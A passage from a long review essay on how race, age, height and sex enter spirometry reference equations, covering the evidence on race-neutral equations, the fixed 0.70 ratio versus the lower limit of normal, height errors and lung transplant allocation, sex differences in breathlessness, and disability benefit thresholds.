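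Vyas and colleagues conclude that the new categories are probably accurate. The differences between groups are in the direction this predicts, but none was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the 110 patients runs from 0.64% to 3.47% a year, which includes the average of every other group. FVC did not follow the pattern, since Black patients whose FVC became abnormal declined at the same pace as those whose FVC stayed normal. The team suspects that the sickest patients died or stopped coming, but it had no data on deaths to check this.

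In the same cohort, GLI Global moved 22 white patients from normal to abnormal, the opposite of its effect on nearly all other white patients. These 22 patients had an average age of 88, so the inflated predictions for old people that Graham and colleagues describe may be part of the reason. However, that inflation is stronger in women, and 19 of the 22 were men.

Non and colleagues compared race-specific and race-neutral equations in COPDGene, an American study of smokers. The race-specific equations were no better at accounting for breathlessness or for the emphysema, trapped air and thickened airways seen on chest scans. This weakens the case for race terms, since a useful adjustment should make spirometry results match lung damage more closely. Race-neutral equations moved up to 19% of Black participants into a worse GOLD grade, but this does not show that all of them were undertreated.

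Holley, Oweis and colleagues (2025), in *Effects from using a race-neutral prediction equation for interpreting spirometry*, studied 1,632 American service members who had spirometry before deployment. Among the 155 whom the military's usual rules would have sent for testing, removing race from the equation raised the number of Black members with an abnormal result from 5 (16.7%) to 14 (46.7%) and lowered the number of white members with one from 6 to 3. An abnormal result under either equation did not predict worse respiratory symptoms during or after deployment, so the change could keep more Black service members from deploying without identifying who would fall ill. The numbers are small, though, and people fit enough to serve may not develop many symptoms for any test to predict.

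Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues (2025), in *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, argue for keeping race in the equations. They fitted new equations to 3,771 patients with normal spirometry at a Californian hospital. Including race reduced the typical error for Black and white patients from 0.36 to 0.33 litres. They also report that 45% of the Black patients whom a race-neutral equation classifies as obstructed are false positives.

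That 45% depends on using the race-specific equation as the benchmark. A "false positive" here is a patient on whom the two equations disagree, and no scan, symptom or later illness was used to determine which one is right. The better fit is real but small, and one of the team's two statistical tests found no significant difference. Few people dispute that healthy Black and white Americans differ in average lung volume, or that a model including race will therefore predict volume a little better. But fitting healthy people's volumes more closely can't show whether the lower volume is harmless.

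The data so far suggest that removing race barely reduced predictive accuracy, and that in Black patients it led to fewer missed cases of disease but more false alarms. Nobody has measured the size of that tradeoff well. Better evidence would come from long follow-up of many Black patients whose results fall between the two cutoffs. Until then, I would give more weight to symptoms and repeat tests than to either label for patients in that gap.

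The choice of equation can affect treatment decisions. Surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer in Black patients, according to research that the 2024 comparison cites. Some patients would lose a chance of a cure, while others would avoid an operation their lungs could not tolerate. Lovinsky-Desir gives the example of a 60-year-old man, 176 cm tall, with weak breathing muscles and an FVC of 2.2 litres, whose doctor must decide whether he needs a machine to help him breathe. His FVC is 57% of predicted under the Black equation, 49% under the white one and 53% under the average.

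### Jobs and compensation

Outside the clinic, a lower percent predicted entitles a Black veteran to more disability pay, but it can disqualify a Black applicant from a fire department. In the 2024 projection, about 216,000 Black veterans gain disability pay, most of them $1,991 or $4,110 a year, and about 150,000 white veterans lose one of those two amounts. The firefighting estimates used the National Fire Protection Association's standard 1582. The association has since replaced it with standard 1580, according to *One Job, One Standard*, so the number of applicants affected today may differ.

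Khazanchi and colleagues argue that the cutoffs were unsound even before race was added. From 1965, the AMA rated partial impairment by percent predicted without citing any validation against the ability to work. In early studies, the exercise capacity estimated from FEV1 differed from the measured capacity by as much as 150%. The 1974 asbestos study also matters here, because if Black and white men need the same breathing capacity for the same exertion, a fire department has reason to care about litres and little reason to compare an applicant with others of his race. GLI Global at least gives the same result for two applicants of the same age, sex, height and lung volume, but that doesn't make the cutoff a good test of whether either can do the job.

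They propose rating workers on overall function, relying less on cutoffs, and encouraging people whom the old equations disadvantaged to seek a new rating. They point to kidney transplants, where centres had to backdate the waiting time of Black patients whom a race-based formula had held back. For workers who would lose money, they suggest that evaluators still accept the old equations for a limited period. They also say that race-neutral equations predict symptoms and hospital admissions better, but in the 2024 comparison the two sets performed about equally.

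The rules are changing unevenly. In July 2024, the panel that edits the AMA *Guides* adopted a proposal to recommend GLI Global, and the AMA says the 2025 edition brings the lung chapter in line with current standards. More than 40 states recognise the *Guides*, but some state laws name an older edition, so a worker's rating can still depend on where the claim is filed. Khazanchi and colleagues list programmes at the Department of Veterans Affairs and two federal workplace safety agencies that required race-based equations as of July 2025.

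In *Standards Improvement Project Phase IV* (2019), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) updated its rule on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers, to use 1999 reference values with separate equations for Black, white and Mexican American people. In July 2025 OSHA proposed another revision, *Cotton Dust* (2025), whose stated purpose is to allow more types of respirator.

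Medicine is moving away from race-based tools, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy research group KFF. It is less clear how far lung laboratories have followed. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues surveyed American lung specialists for *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (2026), but only 66 replied, and 95% of those worked in academic centres, which probably adopt new guidance sooner than small practices. Until the laboratories and the agencies use the same equations, a cotton worker's lungs could be rated normal at the company's annual check and abnormal at the hospital on the same day.

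## Age and height as inputs

Age and height are less disputed than race as inputs because physiologists can explain why both affect how much air a person blows out. But age can also reflect decades of exposure to dust and chest infections, and short stature can reflect undernutrition in childhood.

### Why the ratio falls in healthy lungs

Stretched lung tissue springs back and helps push air out. It also pulls on the small airways that run through it, which keeps them open. *Fixed Airflow Obstruction in Asthma* explains that older lungs have fewer elastic fibres and larger air spaces, so they spring back more weakly. Air leaves more slowly, and some small airways close before the breath ends, trapping air behind them. The review *The aging lung* reports that the rib cage also stiffens and the breathing muscles weaken with age, and both changes reduce FVC.

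FEV1 falls faster than FVC with age, so the FEV1/FVC ratio falls too. *Handgrip Strength and Pulmonary Disease in the Elderly* puts the loss of FEV1 at 25 to 30 millilitres a year from about age 30, and *The aging lung* puts the loss of vital capacity at roughly 200 millilitres a decade. A man of 30 with an FEV1 of 4.1 litres and an FVC of 5.0 has a ratio of 0.82. If he loses 25 millilitres of FEV1 and 20 of FVC each year, he will have 3.1 and 4.2 litres at 70, a ratio of 0.74, even without lung disease. *Asthma in the elderly* reports that the loss of FEV1 can reach 60 millilitres a year after 70, though people differ by more than the predicted decline.

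The 1999 American reference values, which OSHA uses for cotton workers, treat the fall as a straight line for each sex. For white adults, the expected ratio, in percent, is 88.1 − 0.207 × age in men and 90.8 − 0.213 × age in women. The shares below 0.70 in this table are based on the assumption that healthy people's ratios follow a bell curve around those lines.

| Age | Men: expected ratio | Men: lower limit | Healthy men below 0.70 | Women: expected ratio | Women: lower limit | Healthy women below 0.70 |
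|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 1% | 0.85 | 0.76 | under 1% |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 9% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 4% |
| 75 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 33% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 21% |

A 25-year-old man with an FEV1/FVC ratio of 0.71 has a lower ratio than about 98% of healthy men his age but passes the 0.70 rule, while a third of healthy 75-year-old men fail it. The lower limit of normal drops below 0.70 at about age 41 in men and 52 in women, after which the fixed rule is stricter. The Cardiovascular Health Study, cited in *Asthma in the elderly*, suggests similar lower limits for old people, 0.64 at age 65 and 0.56 at 85.

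Burney and colleagues point out that the ratio varies little between regions or ethnic groups, so using one country's values matters less for the ratio than for volumes. The table covers spirometry done without a bronchodilator, while GOLD's rule applies after one. *Can spirometric norms be set using pre- or post- bronchodilator test results* reports that the drug has little effect on people with no smoking history, diagnosis or symptoms, so the shares should be roughly right.

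*Subjects with Discordant Airways Obstruction* covers a population survey of 1,258 Austrian adults aged 40 and over, of whom 24.2% fell below 0.70 and 15.3% fell below their lower limit of normal. More than a third of the people below 0.70 were therefore within the normal range for their age. Only 5.6% of the sample said a doctor had diagnosed them with COPD, emphysema or chronic bronchitis. In *COPD Risk Phenotypes in Older Smokers*, switching from 0.70 to the lower limit moved 30 of 200 smokers into a milder category and none into a worse one.

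### Which rule better predicts admission and death

There is no independent test for obstruction, so counting the cases under each rule can't show which one is right. Researchers have instead followed people to see which rule better predicts who becomes seriously ill.

The main evidence for a fixed cutoff of 0.70 comes from a 2019 study by Bhatt and colleagues, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). It pooled four American cohorts with 24,207 adults, aged 63 on average. Over a median of 15 years, 3,925 participants were hospitalized with COPD or died of it. The best fixed cutoff was 0.71, with a C statistic of 0.696, and 0.70 did practically as well. The C statistic for the lower limit of normal was 0.034 lower than for the best cutoff, a clear difference in a sample of that size.

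Some of that advantage probably comes from age itself, because the 0.70 rule flags more old people, who are more likely to be admitted to hospital or die. But 0.70 also discriminated best among people who had ever smoked and in adjusted models, so age may not be the whole explanation. The result matters less for risk models than for diagnostic rules, since a model can include age and the ratio as separate inputs and doesn't need a cutoff to account for age.

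The meta-analysis *Assessment of comorbidities and prognosis in patients with COPD* separates the people on whom the rules disagree into groups and compares each group with people neither rule flags. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Which rule flags the person | Hazard ratio for death (7 studies) | Hazard ratio for exacerbations (5 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.89 (1.63–2.19) | 3.41 (1.71–6.78) |
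| Only 0.70 | 1.27 (1.14–1.42) | 1.64 (1.09–2.46) |
| Only the lower limit | 1.83 (1.17–2.86) | 1.58 (0.70–3.55) |

People who meet only the 0.70 rule are mostly old and have a modestly higher risk than people who meet neither definition, so it would be wrong to call them all healthy. People who fall only below the lower limit of normal, whom the 0.70 rule misses, are mostly young and die at almost the same rate as people who meet both definitions. The interval for this second group is wide because the group is small.

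Two smaller studies support different definitions of obstruction. In *Respiratory function and its predictive value for health related outcomes*, a cohort study of very old adults, the lower limit was the only definition that predicted death independently of other factors (hazard ratio 2.10). *Symptoms of COPD in the absence of airflow obstruction* compares patients flagged only by the 0.70 rule with patients flagged by both rules, using symptoms, lung tests, scans and blood tests. The two groups were similar, and both differed from healthy people. The study was small and measured patients only once.

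The setting may explain most of this conflict. A doctor orders spirometry because a patient is breathless or has smoked for years, and in such patients a ratio of 0.68 at age 75 is quite likely to mean disease. In general-population surveys, most people with the same result have neither symptoms nor exposure.

GOLD's joint statement with GLI also rests on that distinction. It keeps GOLD's preference for the fixed ratio, which Healio (2024) reported from the 2025 report. As Chipman reports, the two bodies argue that the fixed ratio can detect early disease in people at risk before the lower limit does, and that the lower limit would falsely label some healthy young people if applied without regard to symptoms. According to Singh (2026) in *Q&A*, the 2027 report mostly refines existing guidance. It updates the definitions of early, mild, young-person and pre-COPD, and Joszt's list of the main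 changes does not include the threshold.

Other bodies define obstruction by the lower limit of normal. The American and European societies have done so since 2005, and *New spirometry recommendations from the Brazilian Thoracic Association* does the same. Training data from several countries may therefore mix two definitions of obstruction.

### Damage that counts as normal ageing

The lower limit of normal is based on the assumption that lung function typical of 75-year-olds is healthy at that age. But even lifelong non-smokers have breathed traffic fumes, kitchen smoke and workplace dust for decades. *Fixed Airflow Obstruction in Asthma* cites research that found fewer terminal bronchioles, the last small branches of the airways, in older healthy non-smokers. COPD also destroys these branches. If these exposures caused part of the loss, then part of the fall in the lower limit with age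 reflects damage rather than healthy ageing.

Elizabeth Oelsner, who worked on the 2019 study with Bhatt, similarly warned in the NHLBI announcement that some ways of defining normal lung function might treat low values as normal in women, non-white people and the elderly. The institute compares the fixed ratio to the fixed thresholds for high blood pressure and diabetes. Blood pressure also tends to rise with age, but doctors do not call a high reading normal just because it is common at 80.

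The comparison with high blood pressure is weak in one respect. Diagnosing high blood pressure in old people is useful because treating it prevents strokes, but no inhaler restores lost elastic fibres. A 75-year-old man with a ratio of 0.68, no symptoms and no history of exposure gains little from hearing that he has COPD, even if pollution caused part of the fall in his ratio.

The case against adjusting for age is stronger for prediction. In the cohort of very old adults, the quarter with the lowest FEV1 divided by height cubed, which does not adjust for age, had almost twice the risk of death of everyone else (hazard ratio 1.96). Low FEV1 also predicted mental decline on every scale except percent predicted, which does adjust for age. This is one cohort, and the difference between the scales may be due to chance.

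### Errors in height

Age is usually on the patient's record, but someone has to measure height, and the height exponent magnifies any error. Suppose an operator records 170 cm for a man who is 165 cm tall, an error of 3%. With the exponent in *R/getLMS_GLIgl.R*, his expected FEV1 rises by a factor of (170/165)^2.463 = 1.076, or 7.6%. For a woman with the same heights, the rise is 7.4%. FVC has a larger exponent, so its expected value rises by 8.5% in men and 8.1% in women. The expected FEV1/FVC ratio falls by less than 1% in either sex because the two increases nearly cancel.

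If an overstated height raises a man's expected FEV1 from 3 litres to 3.23, the extra 0.23 litres is about as much as he would lose in seven or eight years of normal ageing. A doctor comparing his percent predicted from two clinics that recorded different heights could easily mistake the difference for disease progression. People who overstate their height make their lung function look worse than it is, while an operator who enters too low a height can hide a real loss.

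Grading severity by the FEV1/FVC ratio alone avoids the problem because it needs no reference equation. *Severity of Airflow Obstruction Based on FEV1/FVC Versus FEV1 Percent Predicted* tested such a scheme, called STAR, on American survey participants aged 18 to 80. STAR and GOLD grades had similar associations with breathlessness and death, regardless of race or ethnicity. However, the ratio can miss worsening disease when trapped air lowers FVC along with FEV1, because the ratio then changes little.

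In old age, vertebrae lose height and the spine curves forward, which shrinks the chest cavity, as *The Role of Mitochondrial Dysfunction in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes. If a woman shrinks from 165 to 160 cm, her expected FEV1 falls by 7.1%, on top of the reduction for age. An average amount of shrinkage causes no problem, because the older people in the reference sample had shrunk too. But if osteoporosis has collapsed her spine, her bent chest restricts her lungs, while her shorter height lowers the expected volume and makes the restricted volume look closer to normal. Entering her height at age 40 would show the loss, but not whether the spine or the lungs caused it.

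When patients cannot stand, laboratories usually estimate height from arm span or from the length of the ulna, a bone in the forearm. Arm span often exceeds height, by an amount that varies with sex, age and ancestry, so the laboratory has to convert it. If a man's arm span is 5% greater than his height and the operator enters it unconverted, his expected FEV1 rises by almost 13%. Even a careful estimate that is 3 cm off changes the expected value by about 4.5%. For these patients, a trend in litres is safer than a trend in percent predicted because it doesn't depend on height.

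### Height as a record of childhood

Accurately measured heights raise a harder problem, because a deprived childhood can reduce both height and lung size. Genes account for much of the difference in height between people who grew up in similar conditions, but they change too slowly to explain why South Korean women born in the 1990s are about 20 cm taller on average than those born a century earlier. GLI Global predicts a 37% higher FEV1 for a woman who is 162 cm tall than for a woman of the same age who is 142 cm tall.

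For example, a woman might have grown to 165 cm with an FEV1 of 3.0 litres, exactly the expected value. Instead, poor nutrition and chest infections leave her 160 cm tall with an FEV1 of 2.7 litres, a loss of 10%. The predicted value at 160 cm is 2.79 litres, so her result is 97% of predicted. Adjusting for height therefore hides about two-thirds of the loss.

Height is still useful as an input, because without it the software would wrongly flag many short people. A short woman who had a healthy childhood has small lungs, but her body also needs less oxygen. Height can't distinguish her from a woman who is short because she went hungry as a child. Early-life information, such as premature birth or serious childhood chest infections, might distinguish them, but spirometry software does not collect it. This omission may become harder to defend. According to the European Lung Foundation's *Protecting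 lung health through the life course*, the second Lancet Commission on COPD called in November 2026 for a shift from trying to eliminate the disease towards protecting lung health throughout life.

Burney and colleagues argue that small lungs should count as a finding in their own right. Low FVC is common in the Caribbean, sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia, and it is associated with vascular and metabolic disorders and shorter survival, with or without obstruction. For prognosis, they would compare everyone with an "aspirational" standard from the USA or Europe, so that poor lung growth in a region would not be treated as normal there. For diagnosing a specific disease that shrinks the lungs, they think regional or local values may work better, because a global standard can't separate that disease from the small lungs common in the region. Their proposal would capture the effect of deprivation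 on lung size for a given height, but not the part of the effect that comes with shorter stature, because the European and American equations also adjust for height.

### When height decides who gets a lung

Lung transplantation uses height differently, as an input added to make a score fairer. Surgeons commonly try to match small candidates with small donor lungs, so a short candidate often has to wait for a short donor. Until 2023 the American system ranked candidates by how ill they were and how likely a transplant was to succeed, without accounting for height.

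Columbia University Medical Center's *Lung Transplant Criteria Biased Against Shorter Patients* reports on 13,346 adults who joined the lung transplant waiting list between 2005 and 2011. Candidates of about 163 cm or less received transplants at a rate 34% lower than candidates between 170 and 177 cm. They were also 62% more likely to die or to leave the list because they had become too ill, and their rate of respiratory failure while waiting was 42% higher. The disparity affected women more than men because women are shorter on average. David Lederer, who led the study, saw no medical reason for the disparity, since small recipients can cope with larger lungs and surgeons can trim donor lungs to fit.

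The United States introduced the composite allocation score on 9 March 2023. It gives points for several things that make a suitable donor hard to find, including height, blood type and antibodies against donor tissue, but gives none for sex.

The height gap narrowed but did not close. In *The short end of the stick*, Alderete, Soto and colleagues (2025) studied 9,383 candidates who joined the list from 2021 to 2024, before and after the change. Candidates of 162 cm or less had a subdistribution hazard ratio for transplant of 0.70 against those between 170 and 176.5 cm. This means their transplant rate was about 30% lower when candidates who die waiting are kept in the count. The shortest candidates' position improved by a factor of 1.15 under the new score, so if 0.70 describes the old system, the ratio under the new one is about 0.8.

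*Early Trends in Access to Lung Transplant by Candidate Biology*, a transplant registry analysis by Lyden, Schladt and colleagues, covers only the new system, from September 2023 to March 2024. Among equally urgent candidates, those 160 cm tall had a transplant rate 38% lower than those 175 cm tall. The points for height were therefore too few to offset the shortage of small lungs. The result is not evidence that the gap has widened since 2011, because the comparison heights and adjustments differ from Columbia's.

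The evidence on deaths is less consistent. Alderete and colleagues reported a hazard ratio for death of 1.60 for the shortest candidates in the new era, while Lyden and colleagues found no significant difference by height. But only 72 candidates in the registry analysis died or became too ill for a transplant, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

Like short candidates, women gained under the new system. *Gender Disparity in Lung Transplantation* (Cho, McKay and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,878 candidates from the year before the change and the year after it. Women's transplant rate rose from 0.68 of men's to 0.84, and their risk of dying on the list did not differ significantly from men's in either year. The points for height probably explain part of the gain, but the new system changed other priorities at the same time, and a comparison of two years can't separate their effects.

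Points can move a short candidate up the list, but they don't increase the supply of small lungs. Lyden and colleagues suggest refining the score further and warn that equal access may not be possible with the donors available. By Lederer's argument, surgeons could help instead by trimming larger lungs, which would let them accept offers that size matching would have ruled out.

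## Sex as an input

Women are shorter than men on average, which accounts for part of the difference in their lung volumes. But a man's lungs are usually larger than those of a woman of the same height and age, so reference equations use a separate formula for each sex. Separate formulas help a doctor judge whether disease has damaged a patient's lungs, but they are less useful for judging how much the patient's lungs allow them to do.

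### Lung and airway size at equal height

Ekström, Schiöler and colleagues studied 3,250 adults (average age 54) from 12 European countries and Australia in *Absolute values of lung function explain the sex difference in breathlessness*. Mean FEV1 was 3.68 litres in men and 2.67 in women, 27% less. Under the GLI-2012 equations, the expected values for a white man and a white woman who are both 55 and 165 cm tall differ by 14.6%, so height accounts for roughly half of the gap. The equations seem to estimate the remaining sex difference about right, since the men and the women in the survey both averaged close to 99% of predicted.

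Women have lower spirometry values than men because their lungs are smaller on average, not because they blow less hard. *Absolute lung size and the sex difference in breathlessness* (Ekström, Sundh and colleagues, 2018) measured total lung capacity, which includes the air that nobody can blow out, in 1,013 people in Gothenburg aged 50 to 64. Capacity averaged 7.21 litres in men and 5.45 litres in women, 24% less.

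Women also have narrower airways. Kipp, Ramsook and colleagues (2026), in *The conducting airways before and after gender‐affirming hormone therapy in transgender individuals*, cite research in which the windpipe and large airways were narrower in women than in men of the same height. In their own comparison group, which they did not match for height, the large airways averaged 10.7 mm across in 12 women and 13.3 mm in 12 men. Part of the difference exists before puberty, and it grows in adolescence as testosterone levels diverge.

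In the European survey, the FEV1/FVC ratio was 0.79 in women and 0.78 in men. Women's narrower airways slow the air, but this presumably doesn't lower the ratio because women also have less air to push out. Sex therefore matters much less for the 0.70 rule used to confirm COPD than for the percent predicted FEV1 used to grade it.

### Normal lungs for a woman, and short of breath

Ekström and colleagues used the European survey to find out why women report more breathlessness than men. Participants rated their breathlessness on a scale where grade 1 means being short of breath when hurrying on level ground or walking up a slight hill. Of the women, 27% were at grade 1 or worse, compared with 14% of the men. The odds of a worse grade were 2.21 times as high for women.

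The team then adjusted for lung function in two ways. Adjusting for percent predicted left the odds ratio at 2.33, because the reference equation already accounts for women's smaller lungs. Adjusting for FEV1 in litres lowered it to 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.14), so men and women with the same FEV1 reported about the same breathlessness.

FEV1 in litres separates men from women so well that adjusting for it is close to adjusting for sex. Comparisons within each sex therefore provide stronger evidence. An extra litre of FEV1 roughly halved the odds of worse breathlessness in both women and men. FEV1 explained 98% of the sex difference in breathlessness, while height explained only 55%. But among 971 healthy people who had never smoked, an odds ratio of 1.65 (1.07 to 2.53) remained after adjusting for FEV1, so lung volume may explain most, though perhaps not all, of the gap.

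The Gothenburg study found the same pattern with total lung capacity. It also tested anxiety, depression, menopause and airway size relative to lung size, and none reduced the sex difference.

The likely mechanism is that walking up a hill takes a certain amount of air, and a person with smaller lungs uses a larger share of their maximum breathing capacity. In laboratory exercise tests, the sex difference in breathlessness disappears when researchers express breathing as a share of each person's maximum.

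Two patients with the same grade of COPD can therefore have quite different reserves. In the European survey, 50% of predicted corresponded to an average FEV1 of 1.34 litres in women and 1.84 litres in men. GOLD puts both in grade 2, although the men's average is 37% higher. The 55-year-old with an FEV1 of 2.2 litres would be in a milder grade as a woman than as a man, but would probably be about as breathless. Ekström and colleagues recommend considering FEV1 both as a percentage of predicted and in litres, and warn that matching men and women on percent predicted in a clinical study puts the women at a disadvantage on breathlessness.

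A model that predicts symptoms from percent predicted also needs sex as a separate input to recover the difference in lung size that the scaling removed.

### Dividing by a floor instead of an average

Miller and Pedersen argued in *New concepts for expressing forced expiratory volume in 1 s* that percent predicted is still biased by sex, age and height. They proposed the FEV1 quotient (FEV1Q), which divides FEV1 by 0.5 litres for a man or 0.4 litres for a woman, values that only about 1% of their patients fell below. Another option is to divide FEV1 by the square or cube of height, which requires neither age nor sex.

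Percent predicted became the usual way to grade COPD partly because studies in the 1970s and 1980s linked it to survival, according to the *New spirometry recommendations from the Brazilian Thoracic Association*. The alternatives predict death better when used without other information about the patient. Russell, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *An updated comparison of standard and novel FEV1 indices*, followed 12,994 American adults, of whom 971 died. Bhatta, Leivseth and colleagues (2021), in *Spirometric Classifications of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Severity as Predictive Markers*, followed 890 Norwegians with COPD for five years, and 146 died. The table gives the C statistic or AUROC for death.

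| Measure | American adults, measure alone | American adults, with age, sex and smoking added | Norwegians with COPD, measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEV1Q | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.702 |
| FEV1 / height³ | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.693 |
| FEV1 / height² | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.689 |
| FEV1 in litres | 0.71 | 0.81 | not tested |
| Percent predicted | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.645 |
| z-score | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.588 |

Age probably explains most of the advantage, because FEV1Q keeps the information about age that percent predicted and the z-score remove. Once a model includes age, sex and smoking, all six measures rank people equally well. Bhatta and colleagues left these factors out on purpose, because clinicians do not explicitly take them into account when making decisions. Their comparison is a fair test of a single number for use at the bedside, but it is weak evidence about a risk model that already includes age.

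In *FEV1Q* (2024), the quotient ranked patients better than the other measures among both Black and white Americans, in a national survey and among people referred for lung transplants. The cutoff for the lowest 1% of FEV1 values differed by no more than 0.01 litres between Black and white people, so it doesn't need a race adjustment.

FEV1Q lost its advantage over percent predicted in sicker patients. Björklund, Palm and colleagues (2025), in *A lung function threshold for survival?*, studied 5,711 people with COPD who depended on oxygen. Both measures had a C statistic of 0.60, and the team considered neither useful for predicting an individual's death. The floors here were 0.3 litres for women and 0.4 litres for men, lower than the original floors, so the floor depends on the sample just as an average does.

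FEV1Q also depends on sex. At 2.2 litres, a man scores 4.4 and a woman scores 5.5, or 25% higher. For the example patient, this gap is wider than the one between 69% and 81% of predicted. Dividing FEV1 by height cubed gives 0.49 litres per cubic metre for both sexes. FEV1Q also removes most of the sex difference in the reserve associated with breathlessness, since a woman with 1.34 litres scores 3.4 and a man with 1.84 litres scores 3.7.

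### When sex enters a score twice

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a scarring disease of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors often estimate a patient's risk of dying with the GAP (gender, age and physiology) index. It gives men one point and women none. Ages 61 to 65 add one point, and ages over 65 add two. An FVC of 50% to 75% of predicted adds one point, and a lower FVC adds two. Gas transfer, which measures how readily gas passes from the lungs into the blood, is also scored by percent predicted and adds up to three points. A total of 0 to 3 is stage I, 4 or 5 is stage II, and 6 to 8 is stage III.

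Sex affects the index directly, because men get one point, and indirectly, because the predicted values used to calculate the two percentages depend on sex. Suppose a man and a woman of 70 are equally tall and both have an FVC of 2.5 litres, but the reference equations predict 3.6 litres for him and 3.0 for her. His FVC is 69% of predicted, which adds a point, while hers is 83%, which adds none. If both have a gas transfer of 50% of predicted, which adds one point each, he has five points and she has three. He is therefore in stage II, with a one-year risk of death of about 16%, and she is in stage I, with a risk of about 6%.

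Using sex twice is not necessarily a mistake. Scaling FVC by sex helps estimate how much of the lung has been lost to scarring. The point for men reflects their higher death rate compared with women who have the same percent-predicted values. It may also stand in for factors the index does not record, such as smoking, dusty work or heart disease. The National Academies' *Chronic Respiratory Disorders* (2024), part of a report for the US Social Security Administration, cites an Australian registry in which 68% of patients with the disease were men. That figure describes who gets the disease and does not show whether men die of it sooner, which is what the point is meant to capture.

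A little algebra shows how closely the two uses are linked. Suppose a model's risk score, on a logarithmic scale, is:

β × ln(FVC) + γ × male + terms for age and height

Here "male" is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Suppose a man's predicted FVC is r times that of a woman of the same age and height. Replacing FVC with percent predicted then gives the same predictions for every patient, as long as the age and height terms adjust and the coefficient for "male" changes from γ to γ + β × ln(r).

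With β = −2 and r = 1.2, the coefficient for male sex falls by 0.36. A model that uses litres could therefore assign men 44% more risk than women with the same FVC, while an equivalent model that uses percent predicted could assign men no more risk than women with the same percent predicted.

The coefficient for sex depends on how the model expresses lung function, so it can't be read as "the effect of being male". The GAP index uses bands rather than logarithms, which makes the equivalence between different ways of expressing lung function only approximate, but the same caution applies. If a hospital changes its reference equations, patients' percent-predicted values shift, but the index still adds the same point for men.

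### Sex at birth, gender and the box on the form

The software uses whatever sex someone entered in a field. Irwig (2020), in *Which reference range should we use for transgender and gender diverse patients?*, explains that laboratory systems usually require a choice between male and female, which determines the reference range. A transgender patient may not know whether to enter their gender or the sex on their legal documents.

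The review *Sex and Gender in Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* uses "sex" for biological attributes, which influence airway shape, and "gender" for social roles, which affect exposure through work such as cleaning or cooking over smoky fuel. A reference equation needs biological sex as an input, but a COPD risk model may get part of its information from gender, even if the field is labelled "sex".

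The European and American lung societies recommend using sex at birth for spirometry, but they acknowledge in their 2022 standard that nobody knows which equation is right for transgender people. For most blood tests with sex-specific ranges, *Approach to Interpreting Common Laboratory Pathology Tests in Transgender Individuals* recommends the range for the patient's affirmed gender once hormone therapy has begun. The exceptions are tests that depend on organ size, for which it recommends the range for sex at birth. Spirometry seems similar to these exceptions, at least for people who started hormones as adults.

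Studies of transgender patients are small. The National Academies describe one study of 15 patients in which clinicians used the female reference for 60% of the transgender men and 75% of the transgender women. The clinicians' choice of reference therefore did not consistently follow either gender or sex at birth.

Kipp and colleagues compared chest scans of 12 transgender adults from before hormone therapy and after one to seven years of it. In the eight who took feminizing hormones, the large airways averaged 13.6 mm across before treatment and 13.7 mm during it, similar to the men in the comparison group. The other four took testosterone, too few for a statistical test. Their windpipes grew on average from 228 to 259 square millimetres in cross-section, but nearly all the airways measured grew slightly, whichever hormones the patients took, possibly because of ageing or sharper scanners.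 All 12 had started hormones as adults, after their airways had grown to adult size.

Testosterone could affect spirometry results by strengthening the breathing muscles. Kipp and colleagues cite a study in which transgender men on testosterone could breathe in and out with more pressure than cisgender women. Stronger muscles might help a patient fill the lungs and blow harder, but higher pressure doesn't necessarily mean a higher FEV1.

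Researchers expect people who took puberty blockers and then hormones in adolescence to develop lungs closer in size to those typical of their gender. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health has therefore designed a procedure based on "hormonal sex at puberty". The clinic asks about gender and sex at birth separately and, if the answers differ, asks about hormone therapy and when it began. If hormones make the choice of reference uncertain, the clinic interprets the results with both the male and female references and gives both reports to the patient and the doctor.

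The procedure also includes a question about chest binders. Some transgender men wear binders to flatten the chest, and these could restrict breathing during the test. In a survey of 1,273 people who had used binders, 52% reported a respiratory complaint.

### Thresholds for disability benefits

The US Social Security Administration sets FEV1 and FVC limits at or below which a person with chronic lung disease meets its disability criteria. From age 20, the limits depend on height and what the rules call "gender", but no longer on age. Boys and girls have the same limits until they turn 13. The National Academies suggest replacing "gender" with "sex recorded at birth".

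Men have higher limits than women of the same height, so a man can qualify with an FEV1 that is too high for a woman of that height to qualify. Ethan Fechter-Leggett, an epidemiologist at the workplace health institute, estimated the effect of this difference by applying the rules to 13,589 adults from a national health survey, once with each person's recorded sex and once with the opposite sex.

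| Criteria | Meet them as recorded | Women who would qualify under men's limits | Men who would not qualify under women's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic respiratory disorders | 188 | 87 | 41 |
| Asthma (FEV1 part only) | 778 | 412 | 185 |

These figures are preliminary and cover the general population rather than people who apply for benefits. The choice of table still matters, and it mattered more for non-Hispanic Black people than for others.

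Men and women need different limits if the purpose is to identify equal amounts of lung damage. But if the purpose is to identify people whose lungs no longer allow them to work, the findings on breathlessness support a single limit in litres for each height, because the 412 women have no more air than men who meet the asthma criterion. The rules make no allowance for the normal decline in lung function after age 20, which suggests that their purpose is closer to the second. It is hard to see why they should adjust for sex but not for this decline.

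The National Academies committee dealt with a narrower problem, the records of applicants who take gender-affirming hormones. If a record contains interpretations with both the male and the female reference, the committee advises Social Security to use the lowest reading. But both interpretations start from the same measured litres, which Social Security compares with its own table, so an official still has to choose the male or the female limit. Tests of oxygen in the blood, which Social Security also accepts for some lung diseases, avoid this choice because they have no sex-specific criteria.

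### Whether women get a diagnosis later

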